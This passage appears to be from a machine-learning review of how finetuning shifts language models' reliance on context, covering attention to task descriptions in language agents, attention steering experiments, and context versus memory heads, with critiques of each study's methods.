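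A further experiment with CINGS suggests the opposite. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on three kinds of data: the original examples, which they describe as close to what the model already knew, counterfactual examples that contradicted its knowledge, and examples about invented entities. The model scored highest on NQ-Conflict, at 75.1%, after training on the original examples, even though the context should help least with those. It scored 62.6% after training on the counterfactual examples and 47.0% after the invented ones, which is lower than after ordinary instruction tuning without any passages.

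The original examples may have needed their context more than this description suggests. In one example, the instruction is to state a fact about recycling, and the response gives the number of tonnes of plastic that Europe recycled in 2018. The topic is familiar, but few models could predict that response without the passage, which contains it almost word for word. This makes the example context-critical by Goyal and colleagues' definition. The researchers didn't measure how predictable the responses were without context, so we don't know how many examples are like this.

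The three datasets also differ in quality and style. GPT-4o wrote the passages for the counterfactual and invented examples. Training on the invented ones lowered accuracy on all 11 tests, including those with no conflict. Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 58.3% to 47.9%, and Goyal and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added counterfactual passages to Alpaca. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the explanation, but it shows that making the context necessary isn't enough to make a model use it well.

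How easily a model can learn to use the context probably matters too. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four artificial tasks, with solved examples in each prompt. When prompts contained more examples, the models relied on them more for operations on bits and strings of letters, but not consistently for arithmetic modulo 10 or a Caesar cipher. The average gradient also shrank only in the first two tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that, in those two tasks, using the examples was easier than learning the rule.

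The timing of the tests may also explain part of the contrast with instruction finetuning. Goyal and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during finetuning, whereas Uzunoglu and colleagues report accuracy only before training and after five epochs. Reliance could also have peaked and declined in Uzunoglu and colleagues' models between those two measurements.

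## Attention to the task description in finetuned language agents

A language agent is a language model that works through a task step by step. At each step, its prompt contains the task description, recent actions and their results, the current observation and usually a list of available actions. The model replies with reasoning and one action. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, found that finetuning such agents made them attend less to the task description and more to the current observation. This resembles the later fall in context reliance during instruction finetuning, except that here attention moves from one part of the prompt to another.

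### Attention per task token

Liu and colleagues finetuned seven models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (four Qwen3 models, two Llama models and Ministral-8B). They trained each model separately on each of three text-based environments for 800 updates: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They measured attention before training and at seven points from update 20 to update 800.

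For an example with task tokens T and response tokens R, in a model with L layers of H heads,

attention per task token = 1/(L·H·|R|·|T|) · Σ_ℓ Σ_h Σ_{i∈R} Σ_{j∈T} α_ij

where α_ij is the weight that response token i gives task token j in head h of layer ℓ. They averaged this over 500 examples per environment and did the same for the tokens of the current observation.

Every checkpoint processed the same 500 prompts followed by the same recorded responses, which the models had not generated themselves. If each checkpoint had generated its own responses, longer reasoning would have spread attention over more tokens, and this alone would have reduced attention to the task. With the text fixed, any difference must come from the model's parameters. However, an untrained model may be processing responses that it would never have generated, and how well the responses match what the model would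 generate also changes during training.

Attention to the task fell overall, and attention to the observation rose. In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment, most heads attended less to the task at the end than at the start. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, where 48% did. The median share was 77%. A head that lost 1% of its attention to the task counts the same in these figures as one that lost half.

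A change in the attention sink is unlikely to explain the result by itself. If heads had only moved weight to or from the opening token, attention to the task and to the observation should have moved in the same direction. But the average attention to the task covers every token of the response, including the reasoning, so it could fall even if the few tokens that name the action still attended to the task as much as before.

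Attention to the task description also fell in two other runs. One trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together for 2,400 updates. The other trained Qwen3-4B for 200 updates by reinforcement learning, sampling eight attempts at a task and reinforcing those that scored above the group's average. Reinforcement learning has no recorded responses to copy, so imitation can't be the only cause of the fall.

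### Replacing the task and keeping everything else

A model that attends less to the task description may still use it as much, because later tokens can carry its content. *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this kind of relay in models that read both images and text. The models received an image and a passage that supported different answers, with an instruction saying which to use. Blocking attention from the answer to the specified source in the deeper layers had a negligible effect. Blocking attention from the answer to the instruction greatly reduced how often the models used the right source, because the instruction tokens had already collected the information. In an agent's prompt, the observation comes after the task description, so its tokens could collect the description's content in the same way. Some of the added attention to the observation might therefore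 retrieve that content.

Liu and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. They took a recorded step and replaced every copy of the task description with a different task, leaving the history, observation and available actions unchanged. In WebShop, for example, the new task might ask for another size of the same product. They replayed the episodes to check that both tasks could still be completed and that the recorded action violated a requirement of the new one. Each model then gave five responses to each of 458 such cases. The table shows how often a response contained the recorded action before training and after 800 updates.

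| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.1% → 15.3% | 0.5% → 7.8% | 6.2% → 7.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2% → 37.9% | 0.2% → 13.3% | 2.3% → 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
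| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The old action became more common in 20 of the 21 cases. But only Ministral-8B in ALFWorld repeated it more than half the time, so the task description still influenced most responses.

Part of the rise probably reflects competence. An untrained model often chooses some other action whatever the task is, and a response without a readable action counts as not repeating the old one. For example, if a model takes the recorded action in 5% of responses under the original task and 1% under the new one, and training raises these rates to 75% and 15%, the old action becomes fifteen times as common under the new task but is still five times as likely under the original. Formatting should matter less after the first 20 updates, and the old action still became more common between updates 20 and 800 in the same 20 cases, but general competence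 could have kept growing during that time.

A model can also avoid the old action without doing what the new task requires. After the joint training on three environments, Qwen3-8B repeated the old action in 7.2% of its ALFWorld responses and took a verified first step toward the new task in 13.3%. Only one first step counted as correct in each case, so some of the remaining responses may also have been sensible.

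To test whether a model might overlook the task because it never restated the description, Liu and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B on responses by GPT-5.4 that restated the task before each action. The old action still became more common between update 20 and update 800 in all three environments, and attention to the task description fell. In one ALFWorld response, the trained model correctly repeated that it had to put two cellphones in a safe, then moved a cellphone to a drawer. A replay confirmed that it could have finished the task in seven actions, starting by going to the safe.

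In this example, the model restated the correct task in its reasoning, close to the action, but still took the old action. The restatement also makes the attention curve harder to interpret, because a model that has just copied the task has less need to attend to the original description.

### Actions that the model can predict without the task

The proposed cause is that an agent's next action is often predictable from the prompt even without the task description. If the agent has picked up a mug and walked to a shelf, the recorded action is probably to put the mug on the shelf. The model can learn to predict such actions without relying much on the description.

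Liu and colleagues tested how often models would act on the context alone by replacing the task description with "xxxx" and prompting the models to ask for clarification if needed. They tested five existing models, not the seven they had finetuned. They separated states in which the context suggested a concrete next step from those in which the choice was open. In ALFWorld, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the context suggested a step and in 29% when it did not. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60% and 2%. Qwen3-8B acted in at least 87% of responses in both kinds of state in every environment.

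Some models mentioned that the task was missing but acted anyway. In the ALFWorld states with an obvious next step, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged the missing task in 91% of the responses where it acted, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

Acting without a task can be reasonable, since an obvious next step may well be the right one. A further test with incomplete tasks shows the harm more clearly. In ScienceWorld, for instance, the researchers removed the rule for which of two boxes an object should go in. The five models could ask for the missing information, but they asked nothing in 82% of 2,250 episodes. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld fell from 84% with the full task to 52% with the incomplete one. In 62 matched episodes it succeeded only with the full task, and in 59 of these it hadn't asked for the missing information.

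These results make the proposed cause plausible, but they don't show that finetuning on predictable actions produced the change in the seven models. Memorised responses may also have contributed, because with batches of eight and about 1,500 examples per environment, 800 updates go through the training data more than four times.

A small model in the paper illustrates why a task description that never changes during an episode might receive a weak training signal. The model predicts each action as a weighted sum of a constant task feature and a varying observation feature. The gradient on the task's weight is proportional to the average error over the episode. If the errors at four steps are +1, −1, +1 and −1, the average is zero and the task's weight doesn't change. If the observation feature is also +1, −1, +1 and −1, its weight receives a gradient of 1. But a sum of separate contributions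 can't represent a task that determines which of two visible objects is the right one, because the task then changes what the observation implies and a model has to combine the two.

Research on robots points to a similar cause. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Encoded but Not in Control* that robot datasets often pair a scene with the same target object, so a model can infer the target without the instruction. When they tested four models in simulation with instructions that named a different visible object, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model. Yet simple classifiers could identify the new target almost perfectly from the internal states of the two models examined. Like the agent with the cellphones, these models represented the instruction but usually didn't act on it.

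Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested the role of unchanging instructions more directly. They kept the robot demonstrations the same but added a sentence to each segment's instruction describing the movement in that segment. Models trained this way moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for models trained with the same budget on only the original instructions. Chance is 50%. Overall task success did not consistently improve. The added sentences changed both the timing and the content of the instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered, but it suggests that a model learns to use language that helps it predict the next movement.

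### Training the response to depend on the task

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood, or TPNLL. For each training example, it compares how hard the response is to predict under its own task and under a similar one, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. Let N_own and N_other be the average negative log-probability per response token in the two cases. The ratio and the loss are

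ρ = N_other / N_own

loss = N_own + λ max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where ρ₀ is the same ratio in the model before finetuning and λ is 0.3. The first term is the ordinary finetuning loss. The second penalises the model when changing the task matters less, in proportion, than it did at the start.

Suppose N_own is 1.2 and N_other is 1.8 before finetuning, so ρ₀ is 1.5. Later, N_own has fallen to 0.40 and N_other to 0.44, so the ratio is 1.1. The penalty is then 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. It disappears if N_other rises to 0.60 while N_own stays at 0.40. Comparing with the initial model seems sensible because some pairs of tasks share a next action. Their initial ratio should be close to 1, so the loss doesn't force the model to treat them very differently.

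Because the penalty uses a ratio, however, it can be satisfied even if the gap between the two values shrinks. In the example, the gap could fall from 0.6 per token to 0.2. The model can also meet the target without changing how it chooses actions, by repeating the task in its reasoning. The repetition is unlikely under another task, which raises the ratio. An earlier version of the paper left restatements out of the penalty, but the later version averages over the whole response.

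The table compares success rates on types of task or product absent from the training data. Each figure averages three training runs. The Qwen3-4B row uses a related reinforcement learning method, which also makes some below-average responses less likely under a different task.

| Model and training | Environment | Plain training | With TPNLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, finetuning | ALFWorld | 57.9% | 65.1% |
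| | ScienceWorld | 32.4% | 37.0% |
| | WebShop | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finetuning | ALFWorld | 26.4% | 29.9% |
| | ScienceWorld | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| | WebShop | 53.9% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | ALFWorld | 46.7% | 59.4% |
| | ScienceWorld | 22.3% | 26.7% |
| | WebShop | 70.4% | 74.5% |

All nine differences favour TPNLL, though several are small compared with the variation between runs. For Qwen3-4B in ScienceWorld, the standard deviation was 4.9 points under both methods, larger than the 4.4-point gain. Three other losses that used the same pairs of tasks gave inconsistent results, so showing the model mismatched tasks is not enough to explain the improvement.

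TPNLL also reduced the repetition of old actions without eliminating it. After reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B repeated the old action in 8.6% of responses with the added penalty and 12.6% without it, compared with 1.4% before training.

### How well the attention curve and the behaviour agree

Attention to the task and sensitivity to a changed task both generally declined during training. Both were higher with TPNLL than with plain training, although TPNLL's loss contains no attention term. This makes a connection between them more likely than the two declines alone would, since many things change steadily while a model trains. But TPNLL also changes the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, so the greater sensitivity may not come from the added attention.

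The comparison between models gives less support for a link between falling attention to the task and repeated actions. In ALFWorld, Ministral-8B had the largest increase in repeated actions but the smallest share of heads with falling attention to the task (61%), while Qwen3-8B had the smallest increase and the largest share (79%). On WebShop, attention fell in 65% of Qwen3-4B's heads, but the model repeated old actions slightly less often. The share of heads is a crude measure, and the size of the fall might match the behaviour better. Liu and colleagues call the association descriptive, and they used separate examples for the two tests, so the results can't be compared case by case.

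*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares a language model's attention when it obeys and when it disobeys an instruction not to produce a particular target. Where most failures occurred, average attention to the target's name in the instruction was 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases.

Training can improve instruction following without raising attention to the instruction. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, finetuned a robot model on demonstrations that paired the same scene with different instructions. Its success rate on new scenes rose from 11% to 48%, but its attention to the words that distinguished the instructions did not change significantly. In a copy trained for longer on more data, that attention fell by 21%, although the instructed object had become easier to read from the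 copy's internal states. Across 24 instructions, the correlation between attention and success was −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.21.

The interval is wide, and this robot model processes instructions in a separate attention step, where words don't compete with the image for weight, so the result may not carry over to language agents. Image positions showing the instructed object attended more to the distinguishing words than positions showing other objects did, and this difference did increase in both copies. An average over all positions, like the one in the language-agent study, would hide that change.

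## Raising attention by hand in language models

If attention to a passage determines how much a model uses it, raising that attention should change the model's answers. Researchers can test this without training by overwriting the attention weights while the model runs. In the 2019 tests on text classifiers, researchers asked whether a prediction would stay the same under different weights. With language models, researchers have mostly asked whether more attention to a chosen part of the prompt produces a specific improvement.

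### The chat template and a hidden sentence

Wang, Bai and colleagues tried raising attention by hand in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, after finding that most instruction-tuned models did worse than their pretrained versions on a simple retrieval task. They hid a sentence, such as one about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a long irrelevant text and asked the model about that sentence. They measured recall, the share of the sentence's keywords that appeared in the answer.

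The loss in recall was tied to the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. All eight instruction-tuned models had lower recall with the template than without it, in the worst case 84.7% compared with 99.3%. The parameters are the same in both cases, so finetuning had not erased the ability to retrieve.

Wang and colleagues then measured attention in one head in a middle layer, from the position that predicts the first new token of the answer. In every model, the template lowered the weight on the user's text and raised the weight on the model's own turn, which already contained the opening words of an answer. But they had picked the head because it gave the user's text the most attention without the template, and that choice alone would produce some decline. Attention to the user's text also fell in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 models at lengths where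 recall was perfect, so less attention didn't always mean worse retrieval.

To test the connection, they raised attention to the user's text by hand. If m is a head's total weight on that text and c is a number between 0 and 1, the new weights are

α′_j = α_j / Z for tokens in the user's text

α′_j = c α_j / Z for all other tokens, with Z = m + c(1 − m)

Dividing by Z makes the weights sum to 1 again. The method comes from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), which reported an average accuracy gain of 22% for LLaMA-7B on four tasks.

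The gains here were much smaller. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, steering raised recall from 0.921 to 0.938, closing a little under half of the gap to the 0.958 it reached without the template. In the 7B version, recall was already 0.992 and rose to 0.994. On DROP, where the model has to count, sort or add up facts from a passage, both models scored slightly lower with steering (the larger one fell from 46.2 to 45.8). Wang and colleagues also chose c from six values by scoring each on the retrieval task itself, so the small gains there probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

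Their choice of heads may explain part of the weak effect. In each layer, they steered only the head that already gave the user's text the most attention, which left little room for an increase. With c = 0.1, a head that gives the text 0.80 of its attention rises to 0.98, while one that gives it 0.05 rises to 0.34.

The steering also raises attention to the hidden sentence and to the irrelevant text around it by the same factor. If a head gives 0.02 of its attention to the sentence, 0.58 to the rest of the user's text and 0.40 to everything else, setting c = 0.1 changes these weights to about 0.03, 0.91 and 0.06. The sentence gains weight, but the irrelevant text still has 29 times as much.

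Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias. The steering results come from their preprint. The abstract of the version published at NeurIPS in 2025 doesn't mention steering and traces the problem to training examples whose responses depend little on what the user supplied.

### Selecting training examples by attention

Goyal and colleagues had identified such examples by how well a model predicts the answer without the context. Wang and colleagues used attention instead. For a response with tokens Y and all the user's text so far, X, their context-dependency score is

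s = (1/|Y|) Σ_{i∈Y} max_h Σ_{j∈X} α_ij

where h runs over the heads of one middle layer. For each response token, the score takes the head with the most weight on the user's text, and then it averages these weights over the response. With a threshold of 0.6, the score marked 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT as context-dependent, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

They added a special indicator token to the marked instructions and finetuned on the whole dataset, so the model could distinguish marked and unmarked examples without any data being discarded. At test time, they added the indicator to every question.

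The indicator helped most where ordinary finetuning had done the most damage. Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT recalled 33.8% of the hidden sentence's keywords without the indicator and 70.1% with it. Accuracy on SQuAD rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. On MT-Bench, which rates general answers from 1 to 10, six of the nine scores improved and three fell, with the largest drop from 6.5 to 5.7.

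These results show that the marked examples differ usefully from the rest, but they are weaker evidence about attention. The score is a total over the user's text, so it tends to favour long instructions, and Wang and colleagues found that it correlates somewhat with length. They also warn that the indicator may carry over other features of the marked examples, such as their style. Marking the longest instructions instead would have been a useful comparison. The scores also came from a finetuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, even when the model being trained was Llama-3-8B. This fits poorly with their argument that the same example can depend on its context for one model but not for another.

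### A bias toward function words

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, July 2026) raised attention to function words in every head and found little benefit. The idea was that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context along a sentence, so more attention to them should help a model keep hold of earlier text. Dangal and Shakya added a bias δ of up to 2 to the score of every function word, before the softmax, in all layers.

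Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that adding a bias is equivalent to multiplying weights and rescaling them. A bias of 2 multiplies a function word's weight by e², or about 7.4, relative to other words. Wang and colleagues' method with c = 0.1 corresponds to a bias of about 2.3 on the user's text.

The table shows the number of seeds (repeated runs with different random samples of Wikipedia text) and the change in what Dangal and Shakya call degradation.

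| Model | Seeds | Result of the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5.0 points worse |

For OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Dangal and Shakya call their finding of harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary. It may well be noise, because the largest loss came with a bias of only 0.1, which changes relative weights by about a tenth.

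It isn't clear what these points measure. The paper presents the results as changes in behaviour, but it gives a formula only for the degradation of attention, which is how much weight a token loses as it gets further away.

The bias raised the average attention weight at a distance of five tokens by 16% in OPT-1.3B (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These rises are surprisingly small for a bias of 2. If function words held 30% of a head's weight, for example, their share should rise to 76%. The starting values almost match the paper's averages for all tokens at that distance, so the 16% and 24% may describe function words and other words together. In that case, attention to function words rose by more than these figures, which makes the lack of benefit more striking.

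Dangal and Shakya list several limits of their study. They checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but the missing benefit matters most at 40 to 90 tokens, where the attention sink could have absorbed the bias. They also used the same bias in every head. The models were only pretrained and had at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the texts were at most 512 tokens long.

They also ran a retrieval test without the bias. Each prompt gave four facts about invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya take this as strong evidence that loss of attention doesn't predict retrieval. But OPT-1.3B had lost less attention at that distance (82%, against 90% for LLaMA-3.2-1B), so the model that kept more attention also retrieved better.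 Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, although attention had fallen. This supports their view better, but the spacing of the facts also changed with the distance.

Dangal and Shakya also inserted commas between content words, roughly where clauses might divide. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a later target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when random content words were inserted at random places. They conclude that function words help through the information they collect rather than the attention they receive. But the commas still slightly lowered the probability, and the two kinds of insertion differed in position as well as in the word inserted.

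A uniform bias can clearly change behaviour when it favours other tokens. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) added such a bias to the instruction in every head of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's success rate rose from 69% to 88% at showing a requested emotion and from 86% to 92.5% at adopting a requested persona. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed at 62.5%.

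Raising attention to an instruction too much can make a model neglect the question. Guardieiro and colleagues also tested an earlier method that forces each head to give the instruction a minimum share of its attention weight. With the minimum set to 0.4, a model told to sound sad and asked to define art wrote about its sadness and never discussed art.

### A scrambled message that drew the most attention

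Attention can also be high without any visible effect on behaviour. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on 50 tasks that required a command-line tool and made the tool fail every time. Once the model had made at least five failed attempts and its next-token predictions had become unusually uncertain, they inserted a message. One version reassured the model in the first person that the failure wasn't its fault and that it could stop. Another contained the same words in random order.

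The table shows each message's length in words and the total attention it received from the model's latest 50 tokens.

| Message | Words | Attention to message | Tasks abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 14% |
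| Reassuring, first person, scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 8% |

The scrambled message received the most attention, but the model gave up no more often than with no message. Santana and Vico attribute the ranking of the messages by attention to how surprising their words were. Length could explain most of this ranking, because attention to the four intelligible messages rises with their word count. Comparing the scrambled and unscrambled versions avoids this problem, since they contain the same words.

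The sample is small. The attention figures cover the 36 tasks in which all five messages were triggered, and abandonment rose from 4 tasks (8%) to 18 (36%). Santana and Vico measured attention in one layer, averaged over its heads, but never changed it, and they say the experiment doesn't establish what attention caused. Three quarters of the model's layers use a different form of attention, which they didn't measure.

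Unsurprisingly, the scrambled message didn't work. The model gave it plenty of attention weight, but it contained no readable permission to stop. The result shows that a large attention weight on a text isn't enough to make a model act on it. It doesn't show that attention was unimportant when the message made sense, because the model couldn't have followed the reassuring message without attending to it.

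### Removing steps of a model's reasoning

Removing text tests its influence without relying on attention weights. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its method, AttriCoT, deletes one reasoning step at a time, runs the model on the remaining text and records how much less probable each later step becomes. A linear model then uses these changes to score how much each step influences each later one.

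They compared this with a method that needs less computation, which sets the attention weights on a step to zero in one layer, rescales the others and passes the result through a shortened version of the network. They judged each method by removing the steps it ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measuring how far the log-probability of the later steps fell. A better ranking should produce a larger fall. On GSM8k, the attention method scored about a third to a half as much as AttriCoT, depending on the model (for example, 107 against 231 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model).

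AttriCoT has an advantage in the test because it ranks steps by the same kind of removal that the test uses. But Thought Anchors, another method that removes steps but measures the effect differently, also scored well above the attention method.

Zeroing the attention weights in one layer leaves the keys and values of later tokens unchanged, even though they already contain some of the step's content. Deleting the step's text makes the model recompute those keys and values without it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their attention method does not account for this difference, which they treat as a second-order effect. The difference could still explain some of the weaker scores. The method also skips any layers between the altered one and the output, which could explain some of them too.

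Deleting one step at a time can miss redundancy, just as ablating one part of a model can. If a later step repeats a result from an earlier one, the earlier step looks unimportant.

### What the steering changes inside a head

As in the text classifiers, moving attention weight between similar value vectors barely changes a head's output. This could apply to function words, which are spread throughout a sentence and collect information from the words around them. An instruction to sound sad differs much more from the rest of a prompt, so moving attention to it could change the output more. This is only a plausible reason for the different results, because nobody has compared the value vectors in the two cases.

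Zeng and colleagues found direct evidence that the value vectors matter. They gave models a system instruction from the developer that conflicted with the user's request, such as an instruction to answer in English when the user wanted French. Without intervention, the models followed the system instruction less than 18% of the time. Steering attention toward it raised this to between 58% and 79%. Multiplying the value vectors by 3.5 for the system instruction and 0.25 for the user's request, without changing the attention weights, raised it to between 70% and 92%.

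Attention steering has a limit that value scaling does not. If a head already puts half its weight on the system instruction, steering can at most double that weight, and any increase reduces the weight on other tokens. Multiplying a value vector by 3.5 always multiplies its contribution by 3.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. Scaling has drawbacks too. A cruder version, which scaled the entire system and user messages, lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%.

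The choice of heads seems to matter fairly little for success. Zeng and colleagues normally changed only heads in which the user's instruction contributed more to the model's first word than the system instruction did. Changing every head worked about as well (83.9% against 83.5% in one setting), but the model got stuck repeating itself in 0.29% of responses instead of 0.02%. Guardieiro and colleagues' bias, which was applied to all heads, also worked. Applying the function-word bias to every head is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it failed, although doing so may have disturbed some heads while helping others.

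Steering may also have little effect if later tokens already contain the passage's information. Steering in every layer while the model processes the prompt changes the information in those later tokens, so it has a stronger effect than steering in one layer. However, the result is harder to predict from any single head.

### What a null result can show

The function-word experiment has a more basic problem. A pretrained model has already adjusted its attention to predict text much like the Wikipedia articles in the test. When a setting is near its best value, small changes in either direction make almost no difference, and large ones do harm. A model could therefore depend heavily on its attention to function words and still gain nothing from increasing it.

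Dangal and Shakya would have had to lower the attention as well, or block it, to detect that dependence. If both raising and lowering it did harm, the weights would matter and already be about right. If neither changed anything, even with a strong bias, there would be much better evidence that the weights are unimportant. The experiment also used only two seeds for each LLaMA model, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

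Steering attention toward an instruction is different because training may not have produced the best setting for that purpose. A model can fit its training data well and still follow the user when the developer wanted it to follow the system instruction. Attention steering has produced some improvement in such cases.

A positive result doesn't identify the original cause either. Steering recovers part of Llama-2-13B-Chat's recall, which shows that more attention to the user's text can help. But the chat template might have lowered recall in another way, such as by changing the value vectors, and the extra attention might only compensate for part of that. A more direct test would be to copy the attention weights from a run without the template into a run with it. If recall then returned to 0.958, the template's effect on attention would account for the loss.

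## Whether finetuning changes the heads that decide the answer

Steering shows how a model responds when somebody changes its attention. To learn what finetuning changed, researchers can identify the heads an answer depends on before and after finetuning and check whether they are the same. These heads are part of a circuit, which consists of the model parts and connections that carry out a given behaviour.

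### Context heads and memory heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, looked for the heads that settle conflicts between the prompt and learned knowledge in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A prompt might state that the capital of France is Rome and then ask for the capital. In the later layers, they found context heads, which retrieve "Rome" from the prompt, and memory heads, which recall "Paris".

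They scored each head by how sensitive the loss L is to the head's output h. The memory score uses prompts on which the model gives the remembered answer:

memory score = (average of |h·∂L/∂h| with "Paris" as the target) − (the same average with "Rome" as the target)

The context score swaps the roles of the two answers. Jin and colleagues then used a more selective method to choose which heads to remove. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of context-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

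They also blocked attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more likely. Blocking attention to the country's name in the same false sentence made that answer less likely, because the model was using the name to recall the true capital. Attention to the context can support either answer, so a curve of total attention to the context, like the one Goyal and colleagues measured, combines the two effects.

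The two kinds of head can overlap. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) describes a "superposition" in which one head serves both roles. Fouilhé and colleagues cite its finding that a slight change in the conflict can make heads switch roles, so changing a single head may not reliably steer a model.

### The same heads before and after instruction tuning

*Rewired or Gated?* compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Instruction tuning might rewire a model, so that different heads decide conflicts between the prompt and what the model learned in training, or it might gate the existing heads, making them act more or less strongly. A typical prompt states that Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball, then repeats the sentence but stops before naming the sport.

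The researchers subtracted the model's output score for "soccer" from its score for "basketball". A head's saliency is a first-order estimate of how much the head's output changes this difference. They computed saliency by comparing the prompt with a copy that replaces "basketball" with "soccer".

The researchers measured overlap as the number of heads in both top-ten lists divided by the number in at least one. Lists that share eight heads have an overlap of 0.67, and lists that share nine have an overlap of 0.82. Averaged over context heads and memory heads, the overlap between base and instruction-tuned versions was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma. Two random lists would rarely share more than one head. The researchers had decided beforehand to count an overlap above 0.6 as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring, so Qwen only just qualifies as gating.

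We would expect the two models' lists to overlap more than random lists do, since the instruction-tuned model started from the base model's weights. A stricter test would compare two lists built for the same base model from different prompts. Without it, we can't tell how many of the one to three heads that differ per list changed because of training and how many differ because of noise in the scores.

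The ablations are stronger evidence. The researchers replaced the outputs of five heads with their average values and measured how often the model still gave the false answer from the prompt. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Version | Follows false sentence | Without five context heads | Without five memory heads | Without five random late heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
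| Llama | Base | 67.5% | −31 | +8 | 0 |
| Llama | Instruction-tuned | 26.3% | −10 | +4 | −1 |
| Qwen | Base | 64.5% | −41 | +20 | −3 |
| Qwen | Instruction-tuned | 22.0% | −12 | +15 | +2 |
| Gemma | Base | 87.0% | −83 | +10 | 0 |
| Gemma | Instruction-tuned | 36.9% | −34 | +25 | 0 |

Suppressing five context heads removed 46%, 64% and 95% of context-following in the base models, and a similar 38%, 55% and 92% in the instruction-tuned ones. The absolute drop was much smaller after tuning because the tuned models followed context less to begin with. A few heads therefore account for much of this behaviour both before and after tuning.

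This doesn't explain why the instruction-tuned models follow the context less. The researchers attribute the drop to a small shift toward memory in the existing heads. They gave each head an index from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head, and the average change was −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. Qwen's heads moved very slightly toward the context, yet its context-following fell by 42 points. The index is also a ratio, so it stays at +1 even if a pure context head becomes half as strong.

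The study doesn't compare attention weights. After tuning, context heads might attend less to the false word, or they might attend to it as much as before but copy it more weakly. The feed-forward layers might also contribute more to the remembered answer.

The connections between model parts overlapped less than the heads did. Among the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.54 for Gemma. The overlap depends on the cut-off, and in all three models it was 0.67 for the top ten connections but between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand.

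### Scepticism or a loss of context reliance

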